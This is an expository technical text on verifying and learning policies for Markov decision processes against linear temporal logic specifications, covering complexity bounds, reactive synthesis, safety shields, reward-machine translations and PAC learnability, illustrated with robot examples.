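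The third step looks for end components. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of actions in each, where those actions can take the agent from any state in the set to any other but never out of the set. Under every policy, a run eventually settles in an end component with probability 1. In the example, the charger paired with "charged" is an end component if the robot always stays. Adding the hall would produce a set that is not an end component, because crossing the hall sometimes puts the robot on the stairs. The four places paired with "failed" form another end component, but the formula is false there.

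More complicated formulas need a more general test, which a Rabin automaton provides. The automaton has a list of pairs of state sets and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from the second set and none from the first.

What remains is to reach the accepting end component as reliably as possible. Let x and y be the best chances of success from the dock and the hall before the robot has been anywhere else. Then

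x = max(0.8, y) and y = 0.6 + 0.3x.

Taking the long way gives x = 0.6 + 0.3x, so x = 6/7, or about 0.857. The short way gives only 0.8, so the best policy always takes the long way, crosses the hall, and stays at the charger. For larger models, a linear program finds these values in polynomial time.

In general, the policy chooses its action from the product state, so it may act differently in the same place at different times. For example, if a robot has to visit the shelves and then the charger, the right action at the dock depends on whether it has already visited the shelves, which the automaton state records.

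The same computation can show that a requirement holds whatever policy the agent follows, because the lowest probability of satisfying a formula equals 1 minus the highest probability of satisfying its negation. In an example from Forejt and colleagues' tutorial, a device that detects a fault has a 0.8 probability of warning before it shuts down, and otherwise shuts down without warning. The highest probability of a shutdown without warning is 0.2, so the probability of satisfying "warn before shutdown" is at least 0.8 under any policy.

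### Where the two exponentials come from

Building the product and running the search take time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton, but the number of states in the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, attributes one exponential to translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic.

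A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves for the same input, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves meets its acceptance condition. Its states record which parts of the formula must still come true. A formula of length n has up to about 2ⁿ combinations of these parts, which accounts for the first exponential.

To see the second, take the formula "at some point an alarm sounds, and exactly ten steps later the door is shut". A nondeterministic automaton needs only 12 states, because it can guess the right alarm and count ten steps from it. A deterministic automaton has to record whether an alarm sounded at each of the last ten steps, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states, plus one for success.

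The product needs a deterministic automaton because a policy chooses each action without access to future states. With a nondeterministic automaton, the policy would also have to choose the automaton's transitions. It would sometimes choose the wrong ones on runs that satisfy the formula, so the computed probability of satisfaction could be too low.

In the alarm example, the formula grows with the delay. But a formula of length proportional to n can also describe a table with 2ⁿ cells, by numbering the cells with n bits. A deterministic automaton may then have to store the contents of every cell, and even if each cell holds only a 0 or a 1, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible tables.

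Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), prove that any algorithm for deciding whether every policy in an explicitly listed MDP satisfies a formula with probability 1 takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Their own algorithm takes time quadratic in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They prove the problem 2EXPTIME-complete, so the lower bound does not depend on any assumption such as P ≠ NP.

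The proof starts from two-player games on a tape with 2ⁿ cells, because deciding who can force a win in such games takes doubly exponential time. The policy chooses one player's moves, and coin flips determine the other's. The MDP has only about n states, too few to store the tape, so the policy has to write out the whole tape after each move, giving each cell's number in binary. The formula requires the policy to follow the rules of the game and to copy the tape correctly.

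To catch errors, coin flips repeatedly pick a random cell, and the policy has to reproduce what it wrote there, so a policy that cheats fails with some positive probability in each round of the game. The formula also requires infinitely many rounds. If the policy's player has a winning strategy, an honest policy satisfies the formula with probability 1; otherwise, every policy satisfies it with probability 0.

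### Checking one finished policy

Checking a single policy takes much less computation. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the environment becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next one. For an explicitly listed chain, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis gave an algorithm that tests whether a formula holds with probability 1. Its running time is linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete.

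Their algorithm removes the temporal operators one at a time, starting with the innermost. For "p until q", it computes the probability that the statement holds from each state. It then splits every state where this probability is strictly between 0 and 1 into two copies, one for the runs on which the statement holds and one for the rest.

If the robot always takes the long way, for example, the hall splits into a copy that leads to success and a copy that leads to failure. The success copy leads to the charger with probability 0.6/(6/7) = 0.7 and to the dock's success copy with probability 0.3. The failure copy leads to the stairs with probability 0.7 and to the dock's failure copy with probability 0.3. A new label on the success copies then replaces the "until" statement in the formula. Removing a temporal operator this way at most doubles the number of states, and the process repeats until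 the formula has none left.

These copies contain information about the future. This is harmless in a Markov chain, which involves no decisions, but in an MDP it would let the policy react to events that have not happened yet, so the algorithm does not extend to MDPs.

Model checking for systems without probabilities, which asks whether every possible run satisfies an LTL formula, is also PSPACE-complete. Sistla and Clarke proved this in 1985, and Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, describe it as well known. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the result as a limit on verifying alignment, but grants that it concerns the worst case. When the states are listed explicitly, the result is weak evidence for this limit, because the hardness then comes from long formulas and, as Courcoubetis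 and Yannakakis observe, programs tend to be large and specifications short.

### Simpler formulas

*Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications* (Kini and Viswanathan, 2017) shows how the complexity for MDPs depends on the formula's operators. For an explicitly listed MDP, Kini and Viswanathan ask whether some policy satisfies the formula with at least a given probability above 0, and whether some policy satisfies it with any positive probability. Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. The formulas may also be Boolean combinations of formulas built from the listed operators.

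| Operators | At least a given probability | Any positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually, and | PSPACE | NP |
| Eventually, and, or | EXPSPACE | NP |
| Eventually, always, and, or | 2EXPTIME | NP |
| Eventually, next, and | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |
| Eventually, next, and, or | EXPSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Eventually, always, next, and, or | 2EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

The hardness results in the middle column hold even when the required probability is exactly 1, so the difficulty does not come from calculating with awkward numbers. The right-hand column is less useful for finding policies, since a positive probability may be only one in a million. But it is what an inspector needs when the formula describes a failure, because if no policy has a positive probability of causing the failure, every policy avoids it with probability 1.

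The PSPACE result relies on automata that are large but whose loop-free paths are short. For example, an automaton may need 2ⁿ states to record which of n rooms a robot has visited, but this record changes only when the robot visits a new room, so it can change at most n times. An algorithm can explore these short paths one at a time without storing the whole automaton.

Another way to reduce the computation is to switch to PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability that both sensors fail together is below 0.05". PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each probability statement. Forejt and colleagues explain that the time needed to check a PCTL formula grows polynomially with the size of the model and linearly with the size of the formula, if a time limit of k steps adds k to the formula's size. However, PCTL cannot assign a single probability to "eventually at the charger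 and never on the stairs", because this combines two temporal operators.

### An environment that works against the system

In reactive synthesis, the environment is an opponent rather than a source of random events. In each round, the environment sets some input variables and the system responds by setting its output variables. The problem is to decide whether the system has a strategy that satisfies a given LTL formula whatever the inputs are, and to construct one if it exists. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that the decision problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula.

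*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that earlier attempts at synthesis only checked that some run satisfies the formula, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. This check ignores the opponent. Pnueli gives the example of a system that must issue a grant exactly when a request is still to come. Many runs meet this requirement, but no system can guarantee it without seeing the future.

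Some requirements are much easier to enforce. In a safety game, the system only has to avoid bad states forever. An algorithm starts with the set of all other states and repeatedly deletes every state where each available action could lead out of the set. When nothing is left to delete, the remaining states are exactly those from which the system can stay safe. In a reachability game, the system has to reach a goal. An algorithm starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state with an action that is certain to lead into the set. Both algorithms take polynomial time if the input lists all the states.

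Suppose an opponent chooses among the outcomes that have positive probability in the robot's environment. To keep the robot off the stairs, the algorithm first deletes the hall, because crossing it may lead to the stairs. It then deletes the dock, because the short way may lead to the stairs and the long way leads to the hall. Only the charger remains, so no policy that starts at the dock can guarantee safety, even though the best one succeeds with probability 6/7 when the outcomes are random.

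A shield uses such a set at run time to check each action that a policy proposes and block any that could lead out of the safe set. At the charger, it lets the robot stay but not leave. The policy can be an unverified neural network, because the guarantee depends only on the shield and the model. If the model leaves out a possible outcome, such as a colleague pushing the robot down the stairs, the guarantee no longer holds. A safety shield also does not ensure progress. If the robot could wait at the dock, the shield would let it wait there forever without charging.

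Synthesis from full LTL can also be reduced to safety games. *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (Raskin and Tsai, 2024) describes a method that avoids the usual way of making the automaton deterministic. It uses an automaton in which a run satisfies the formula if every sequence of moves visits bad states only finitely often. Strengthening this condition to at most K visits turns the problem into a safety game. Any strategy that wins this game also satisfies the original formula, and if the formula has a winning strategy, the safety game can be won for some large enough K.

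For each of the automaton's m states, the algorithm only has to record the largest number of bad visits on any sequence of moves that leads to that state. Counts above K can all be treated as the same, so there are at most (K + 3)^m possible records. Since m can be exponential in the length of the formula, the worst case is still doubly exponential, but a search that starts with small values of K may finish early.

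### GR(1) specifications

Bloem and colleagues study a class of specifications called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. These have the form

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ),

where each p and q describes a single moment. If the environment makes every p true infinitely often, the system must do the same for every q. The designer can add rules about the starting state and about single steps. In one of the paper's examples, a lift may move at most one floor at a time and must eventually answer every call.

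For an environment with N states, the algorithm takes on the order of m · n · N² symbolic steps, each of which processes a whole set of states. It avoids both of the general method's exponential blowups because the designer supplies the requirements in deterministic form. But v yes-or-no variables give N = 2^v states, so the time can still be exponential in v.

The paper's main test was an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared connection on a chip. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one. The size of the handwritten circuits hardly depended on the number of devices.

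Writing the specification was also hard, because the official standard left many details open. Mistakes showed up quickly, since either no circuit could satisfy the specification or the resulting circuit behaved nonsensically, but finding the cause was harder.

A GR(1) specification requires the system to meet its guarantees only if the environment satisfies the assumptions. This leaves a loophole, because a strategy can satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. For example, if the specification assumes that a doorway is clear infinitely often, a robot can satisfy it by parking in the doorway permanently.

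### Models described by variables

The polynomial bounds for models are all in terms of the number of states, which is exponential in the number of Boolean variables (Liberatore, 2004). A factored MDP is described succinctly by such variables. Deciding whether some policy reaches a goal in a factored MDP with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete, even if every variable is observable. (Hidden variables make the problem harder still.) If the goal must be reached within polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

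A short formula does not help here, because the exponential growth is in the size of the model. The model also grows exponentially with the number of agents that share an environment. Ten robots that move independently among the four places have 4^10 = 1,048,576 joint states, and thirty have more than 10^18, while a three-state automaton only triples these numbers.

### Current tools

PRISM and Storm implement the methods for known MDPs, and several other tools solve LTL synthesis problems despite the high worst-case complexity. Raskin and Tsai extend synthesis to the case where the designer has no model of the environment, only recorded samples of the inputs it sends to the system. They assume the system's actions do not affect those inputs. The system must satisfy an LTL formula on every possible input sequence and should also maximize average reward on the samples.

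Raskin and Tsai's algorithm first works out which partial runs still allow the system to satisfy the formula. For the samples, it then chooses the allowed outputs that earn the most reward, and generalises these choices into a finite-state controller. Choosing the best outputs is NP-complete, even when the actions the formula allows are already known. For this step they use an SMT solver, which extends satisfiability solving to constraints such as arithmetic.

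If the system's actions affect the environment and the transition probabilities are unknown, researchers often keep the product but attach rewards to its transitions. An ordinary learning algorithm can then search for the policy, as Alur and colleagues describe.

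## Translating temporal logic into rewards

To train a robot on an LTL specification with ordinary reinforcement-learning software, an engineer must first turn the formula into rewards. Alur and colleagues call such a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the rewards also maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula, whatever the environment's transition probabilities are.

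Formally, the translation is a computable function. Its input is the formula, the environment's states, actions and starting state, and a labelling that gives the propositions true in each state. Its output is a reward, which may depend on history, and a discount factor if the reward is discounted. The problem is difficult because the engineer has to choose the reward before learning the transition probabilities. An engineer who knew them could compute the best policy from the product of the environment and the automaton, then give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with that policy.

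### Why discounted reward fails

Suppose the specification is "eventually reach the shelves". The obvious reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, so with discount factor γ, an arrival after k steps is worth γᵏ. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that Q-learning and other standard discounted methods score reachability this way. But the specification is satisfied equally whether the agent arrives after one step or a million.

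The robot has two routes. A shortcut takes it to the shelves in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. The other route takes one step into a corridor, where a door lets the robot through to the shelves with probability p at each step. The corridor is certain to work eventually, however small p is. The shortcut has a value of 0.5γ, and the corridor has a value of

γ · pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ).

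| Discount factor γ | Door probability p | Value of shortcut | Value of corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.074 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.4995 | 0.908 |
| 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.4995 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.909 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the optimal policy takes the shortcut and fails half the time. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the corridor optimal for this door. But the corridor has the higher value only if γ is greater than 1/(1 + p), so for any γ below 1, the optimal policy still takes the shortcut if the door is slow enough.

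A cleverer reward does not help either. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for this specification, using much the same environment. Let q be the probability that the shortcut works, and take any proposed discount factor and any reward between 0 and 1. (Rescaling rewards to this range does not change which policies are optimal.)

1. Set q = 1 and p = 0, so that the shortcut always works and the door never opens. Only the shortcut reaches the shelves, so its discounted total must exceed that of waiting in the corridor forever. Call the difference ε.
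2. Choose a number of steps t such that all rewards after step t are worth at most ε/2 in total. Such a t exists because these rewards are worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), which shrinks towards 0 as t grows. For the arrival reward with a discount factor of 0.9, ε is 0.9 and t = 30 is enough.
3. Raise p slightly above 0, by so little that the robot is almost certain to be still waiting after t steps. Its rewards up to then are almost certainly those of waiting forever, and later rewards add at most ε/2. The corridor's value is therefore still well below the shortcut's.
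4. Lower q slightly below 1. The shortcut's value falls only slightly, so it remains the optimal choice. But it now has a chance of failing, while the corridor is certain to succeed.

The proof places no limit on the reward's memory, so it rules out every history-dependent reward as well as every reward machine.

Safety specifications fail for a similar reason. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of putting the robot on the stairs immediately and is otherwise safe, while a second policy never puts it there. The reward must give the second policy a higher value. If the second policy instead had a tiny chance of putting the robot on the stairs at each step, its discounted value would hardly change, but the robot would be certain to end up there eventually. The first policy would then be safer but still have a lower value.

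In both cases, a tiny change in the probabilities barely changes the discounted value but greatly alters the chance of satisfying the formula. Since reachability and safety are among the simplest LTL specifications, there is no optimality-preserving translation from LTL to discounted reward.

### Changing the environment as well as the reward

Engineers often train the robot in a modified environment, such as the product of the original environment and an automaton. Alur and colleagues allow for this with a more general kind of translation, which may add states and actions as long as the engineer can simulate the new environment without knowing the probabilities, by calling the original simulator at most once per step.

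One such modification replaces several discount factors with a single one. Suppose the factor is 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in others. To use 0.99 everywhere, the engineer adds a 1 in 11 chance (1 − 0.9/0.99) that the robot moves to a dead end from each state that had a factor of 0.9, and multiplies the rewards in those states by 1.1. Every policy then has the same value as before.

Several methods for LTL use modifications of this kind. In Hahn and colleagues' method, each visit to an accepting state of the automaton ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ, and the robot's goal is to make the run end this way. A run that keeps visiting accepting states forever is certain to succeed, while one that visits them only a few times will probably fail. Bozkurt and colleagues instead use two discount factors, with the smaller one in accepting states.

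Both methods are correct if λ or the larger discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities, as with the threshold 1/(1 + p) in the corridor. Engineers therefore pick a large default value and hope it is large enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also proves, under an assumption common in this literature, that suitable rewards and discount factor exist. Such a guarantee is much weaker than an optimality-preserving translation for an engineer who has to choose the numbers in advance.

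A translation is robust if policies close enough to optimal for the reward are also close to optimal for the original specification. Robustness matters in practice because learning algorithms usually find only approximately optimal policies. Alur and colleagues also prove that no robust translation exists from safety specifications to discounted reward, even with a changed environment, if each step of the new environment uses at most a fixed number of steps of the old one. Whether an unbounded number of steps would help is an open problem, although simulating such an environment might be impractically slow.

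### Limit-average reward

Under limit-average reward, a long delay does not lower a run's value. For "eventually reach the shelves", Alur and colleagues use a reward machine with two states. It gives a reward of 0 per step until the robot first arrives and 1 per step afterwards, even if the robot leaves again. A run therefore averages 1 if it reaches the shelves and 0 if it does not, so a policy's value equals its probability of success. The shortcut has value 0.5 and the corridor has value 1, however slow the door is.

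Safety works the same way with the rewards reversed. The machine gives 1 until the robot breaks the rule and 0 from then on.

These are abstract reward machines, which read only labels such as "at the shelves", not the environment's states or the robot's actions. A designer can write one without knowing the building's layout, and it works in every environment that uses the same labels.

No abstract reward machine works in every environment for "infinitely often at the charger". Suppose a machine gives 1 for each step at the charger. The robot can try a risky passage, which is equally likely to leave it at the charger forever or stuck elsewhere, or it can patrol a long circuit that passes the charger every 1,000 steps. The expected long-run average reward is 0.5 for the passage and 0.001 for the patrol, although only the patrol is certain to satisfy the formula. A machine with memory could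 instead give 1 whenever the robot has been at the charger in the last 100 steps. This would raise the patrol's average to 0.1, which is still below 0.5, and a longer circuit would lower it again.

Alur and colleagues extend this argument to every abstract machine with limit-average reward:

- A machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat a loop if the robot stays away from the charger long enough. Such a loop must have a lower average reward than any loop the machine follows while the robot is always at the charger. Otherwise the machine would fail in an environment that offers only these two options.
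- There are finitely many loops, so some fixed gap ε separates the two kinds.
- Take a part of the machine that, once entered, it never leaves. From a loop there, it can read one visit to the charger and return to the same loop. If the robot stays away for long enough between visits, the average comes within ε/2 of the loop's own average.
- The run still satisfies the formula. The machine therefore fails in an environment that offers this run and a slightly unreliable way of staying at the charger forever.

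### Why memory is necessary

The two-state machine for reachability uses memory to record whether the robot has arrived. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that limit-average rewards without memory cannot express every LTL specification, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

In one example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can circle on its current road or go to the station and come back. A successful policy makes one visit and then circles forever, so its limit-average reward is the reward for circling. A policy that never visits the station has the same average, so no reward for individual transitions can make one policy better than the other. A reward machine solves this by using three states to track whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and rewarding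 it only while the count is one.

The formula in this example concerns an event that happens only once, and a single event does not change a long-run average. But memoryless rewards also fail for some formulas about what happens infinitely often, if the probabilities are unknown. Suppose a robot should visit either of two chargers infinitely often. From its dock, it can take a one-way passage to the first charger and stay there, or wait for a lift that takes it to the second charger and back. If the passage always works and the lift never comes, a step at the first charger must have a higher reward than a step of waiting. If the passage occasionally fails and the lift comes once in a million steps, the averages are almost the same as before, so the rewards still favor the passage, even though only waiting for the lift is certain to satisfy the formula.

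### A translation for known transitions

Alur and colleagues left open whether every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation to limit-average reward when the reward machine can depend on the environment's states and actions. Le and colleagues proved that such a translation exists for every omega-regular objective, including every LTL formula. Their result is consistent with the impossibility result for abstract machines because their machines read states and actions, and the designer builds a new machine for each environment.

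They first solve an easier version, in which the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. This is enough to find the product's accepting end components, where the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formula. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the unknown probabilities matter only for the remaining task of reaching one of these components.

A reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component does not guarantee that the robot satisfies the specification. Suppose the robot should visit the charger infinitely often, and from the dock it can wait or go to the charger, which leads back to the dock. The dock and the charger form an accepting end component. A robot that waits at the dock forever stays inside this component and earns the full reward without ever visiting the charger.

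Le and colleagues avoid this by selecting smaller components that contain exactly one action for each state. A robot that follows these actions visits every state in the component infinitely often, with probability 1. In the example, the selected action at the dock is to go to the charger.

The machine runs the automaton and gives a reward of 1 at each step in a selected component. If the robot deviates from the selected action, the machine moves to a sink state and gives 0 forever. The robot earns its reward for following a reliable plan rather than for each visit to the charger, so a patrol that reaches the charger every thousand steps has the same limit average as one that reaches it every ten.

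V(π) denotes the limit-average reward of a policy π, and P(π) denotes the probability that π satisfies the formula. The proof uses two facts.

- V(π) ≤ P(π) for every policy π, because a run has an average of 1 only if it stays in an accepting component, and otherwise has an average of 0.
- For every policy π, there is a policy π′ with V(π′) ≥ P(π). It copies π until it reaches a selected component and then follows the selected actions.

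The highest values of V and P are therefore equal. If π has the highest V, then P(π) is at least that large, so π also has the highest P. By the same reasoning, a policy within 0.01 of the best average is within 0.01 of the best probability, so the translation is robust. This is consistent with the impossibility result for discounted reward, because the limit average can jump when the probabilities change slightly.

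The machine needs only one more state than the deterministic automaton. Le and colleagues also show how to select the components in time polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the automaton. The automaton's size can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so the whole translation is fast only if the designer supplies the automaton or the formula has a small automaton.

### Recording transitions when they are unknown

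If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to learn them during the run. Each of its states consists of the automaton's current state, a flag that is up or down, and the set of product transitions seen so far. The machine uses this set to compute which components appear to be accepting. It gives a reward of 1 when the flag is up and the robot is in a selected component. The flag goes down if the robot deviates from the selected action and goes up again when the robot discovers a new transition, because the new transition may change which components exist.

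Suppose a robot should eventually stay at the charger forever. In every transition the machine has recorded so far, the action "stay" keeps the robot there, so the machine treats the charger as an accepting component and gives a reward of 1 at each step. After two million steps, the robot slips into the hall for the first time. The machine records the new transition, which shows that "stay" does not guarantee that the robot remains at the charger. If the robot has no other way of staying there, it will receive no more reward, and its limit average will be 0 despite the two million rewarded steps.

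A mistake of this kind cannot last, because a robot that keeps taking an action with some chance of leading out of a component will eventually leave it with probability 1. An average of 1 is therefore almost always due to a real accepting component. Conversely, if the robot enters a real accepting component and follows the selected actions, the machine will eventually record every transition inside it. Both inequalities still hold, so the translation preserves optimality.

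The drawback is the large number of machine states. With ten product states and two actions, there are 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 possible transitions and up to 2^200 sets of transitions, or about 1.6 × 10^60. The flag and the automaton state multiply this number further.

Running the machine is much easier than writing it out. The current set takes 200 bits, one for each transition, and it can change at most 200 times in a run because transitions are never removed. Selecting components from the set takes polynomial time. The machine's size is a problem mainly for the learner, which has to treat the machine's state as part of the environment. If an algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state, or needs samples in proportion to the number of states, its learning problem may be exponentially larger than the original one.

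Le and colleagues write of their translation's size, "we conjecture that this size is minimal". Their preceding sentence mentions both the exponential size of the general machine and the automaton-sized machine for known transitions, so it is not clear which one they mean. A lower bound could only concern the worst case, because a constant reward with no memory is enough when every policy satisfies the formula. The conjecture appears to be still open in December 2026, and a much smaller machine may be enough for unknown transitions.

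### Smaller machines under stronger assumptions

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential size by restricting both the environment and the specification. The environment must be communicating, meaning the robot can get from any state to any other under some policy. The specification must be an absolute liveness property, meaning a run that satisfies it still does after any finite beginning is added. "Infinitely often at the charger" qualifies, but "never on the stairs" does not.

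The reward machine has the same states as the automaton and gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. The agent can reset the automaton to its starting state at any time, for a penalty, because some automata have parts that the agent cannot otherwise leave. For "eventually always in the hall, or eventually always out of it", the automaton enters a part that corresponds to one of the two options, and without resets the agent could not explore the other.

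This reward resembles the one that failed for "infinitely often at the charger", which also rewarded each visit. That counterexample relied on a passage that could leave the robot stuck, which cannot happen in a communicating environment. The best probability of satisfying the formula is then always 0 or 1, so a policy does not have to choose between reliability and frequent visits.

The penalty must be large enough to stop the agent from resetting repeatedly. If every positional policy that keeps resetting does so at least once per 1,000 steps on average, a penalty above 1,000 is enough, but this frequency depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. In ten benchmarks, Kazemi and colleagues used a penalty of 1 in eight, 2 in one and 150 in another. They tuned it by hand and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal, a check that requires knowing the environment.

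The guarantee also covers only policies that are positional in the product. For "eventually always in the hall", a policy with unlimited memory could leave the hall and reset at longer and longer intervals. It would earn the same average reward as staying in the hall forever but never satisfy the formula. Because of these two limits, the construction is not an optimality-preserving translation, but accepting them makes the machine small enough to use. The experiments found optimal policies in environments with up to 2,592 states, whereas Palasamudram and colleagues note that the general translation has no implementation.

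*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the range of specifications by building reward machines that can store numbers, for rules such as "after moving north by some distance, move south by the same distance". No finite machine can handle this rule for arbitrary distances, so these machines may have infinitely many states. The designer still chooses the reward for each outcome, and the construction does not guarantee that the optimal policy is the one most likely to follow the rule.

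Palasamudram and colleagues do not use rewards. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and uses these estimates directly to compute a policy for reaching the goal. This avoids the translation, but the algorithm must still learn about rare transitions.

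## Learning to satisfy temporal-logic goals from experience

Rare transitions limit every method of learning to satisfy an LTL formula from experience, whether or not it uses rewards. A PAC guarantee with tolerance ε and failure probability δ requires a bound on the number of samples that holds for all transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible exactly when the LTL formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "At the charger for the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually at the shelves", "never on the stairs" and "infinitely often at the charger" are not.

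### Two mirror-image environments

Suppose a robot in a lobby should eventually reach the shelves. The lobby has two unmarked buttons. Each press of one takes the robot to the shelves with probability p, and each press of the other takes it to a locked storeroom with probability p. Otherwise, the robot stays in the lobby and can press again. Button A leads to the shelves in the first of two possible buildings, and button B does in the second. In either building, the robot reaches the shelves with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the right button until it works.

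The proof that no learner can guarantee a good policy in both buildings has three steps.

1. Until the robot leaves the lobby, it has the same experience in both buildings, and its chance of leaving at each step is p whichever button it presses. A press that leads to the shelves in one building leads to the storeroom in the other. A policy that succeeds with probability x in the first building therefore succeeds with probability 1 − x in the second, so it cannot be within 0.1 of perfect in both.
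2. If a learner's samples contain no exit from the lobby, they are equally likely to have come from either building. In at least one building, the learner then has at most a 1/2 chance of choosing a good policy.
3. The probability that N samples contain no exit is at least (1 − p)^N, so in one of the buildings the learner fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N / 2. To keep this at or below δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

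| Exit probability p | Chance of seeing any exit in 100,000 trials | Minimum trials for a 90% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1,609 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 161,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 1.6 billion |

If the exit probability p is one in a million, a learner with 100,000 trials can guarantee only about a 55% chance of success. More trials help for this value of p, but no fixed number is enough for every p.

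The theorem limits what a learner can infer from samples, and its definitions ignore computing time. They even let the learner sample any action in any state without travelling there first. A faster computer would not help, because samples without an exit contain no information about which building the robot is in. A floor plan would help because it provides that information.

### Extending the argument to other formulas

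Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. They show that each of these formulas has an "uncommittable" run, which repeats a loop forever, but leaving the loop after any number of rounds could still change whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, staying at the charger forever satisfies "infinitely often at the charger", but leaving for good after a million steps violates it.

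Adding a charger to the lobby turns this run into a pair of buildings. One button now leads to a room with another charger, where the robot stays forever, and the other leads to a room without a charger. The robot satisfies the formula exactly when it leaves by the correct exit, so the same lower bound applies.

The loops come from the formula's deterministic automaton. If no accepting loop had a path to a rejecting loop, every satisfying run would have a finite prefix that is enough to confirm the formula. If no rejecting loop had a path to an accepting loop, every violating run would have a finite prefix that is enough to refute it. A formula with both properties is finitary, so the automaton of any other formula has at least one of the two kinds of path.

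For finitary formulas, a learner can combine the environment with the formula's automaton, give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and use a known PAC algorithm for a fixed number of steps. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. But it also grows with the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

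Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker theorem in 2021, that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety specifications. Many individual safety specifications could still be learnable under this theorem, whereas Yang and colleagues determine learnability for each formula separately. Alur and colleagues also conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for limit-average rewards, because these rewards can express safety. Translating a formula into such rewards therefore does not avoid the problem.

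### Experiments with existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues tested whether the number of samples existing algorithms need depends on p. They built 15 algorithms by combining five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). In the two-button environment, they tried five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations of p and sample size, they ran each algorithm repeatedly to estimate how often it learned a policy within 0.1 of optimal.

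In the results they discuss in detail, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. Lower values of p required more samples to reach a success rate of 0.9. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential, but they lowered p by a constant factor each time, so growth proportional to 1/p would also look exponential from one value to the next. Over the same range of p, the theoretical minimum rises from 16 samples to 1,609.

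Results were similar for the other algorithms and in a second environment, a grid with trap squares where the robot's moves failed 60 to 90 per cent of the time. Both environments are tiny, but they show a practical difficulty. An engineer who does not know p cannot tell which curve applies or when to stop training.

### Knowing more about the environment

A learner can recover a guarantee by assuming a known lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. It can then calculate how many tries of an action would almost certainly reveal any possible outcome, and treat an outcome that never appears in that many tries as probably impossible. However, someone has to supply p_min. The guarantee no longer holds if the environment contains a transition with probability below p_min, and setting p_min low to be safe requires more samples.

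Knowing which transitions are possible, without knowing their probabilities, solves the two-button problem but not every problem. Suppose one button leads to the shelves half the time and to the storeroom half the time. A second button can also lead to either place, each with its own tiny, unknown probability. The learner has to find out which of these two probabilities is larger, and no fixed number of tries is enough to do so.

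*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time. This is roughly how long a finite run must be to show, with high probability, the behaviour that an infinite run would keep repeating. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in this time, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. But the recurrence time depends on the unknown probabilities. In the lobby, it grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, because the robot has to leave before its long-run behaviour begins.

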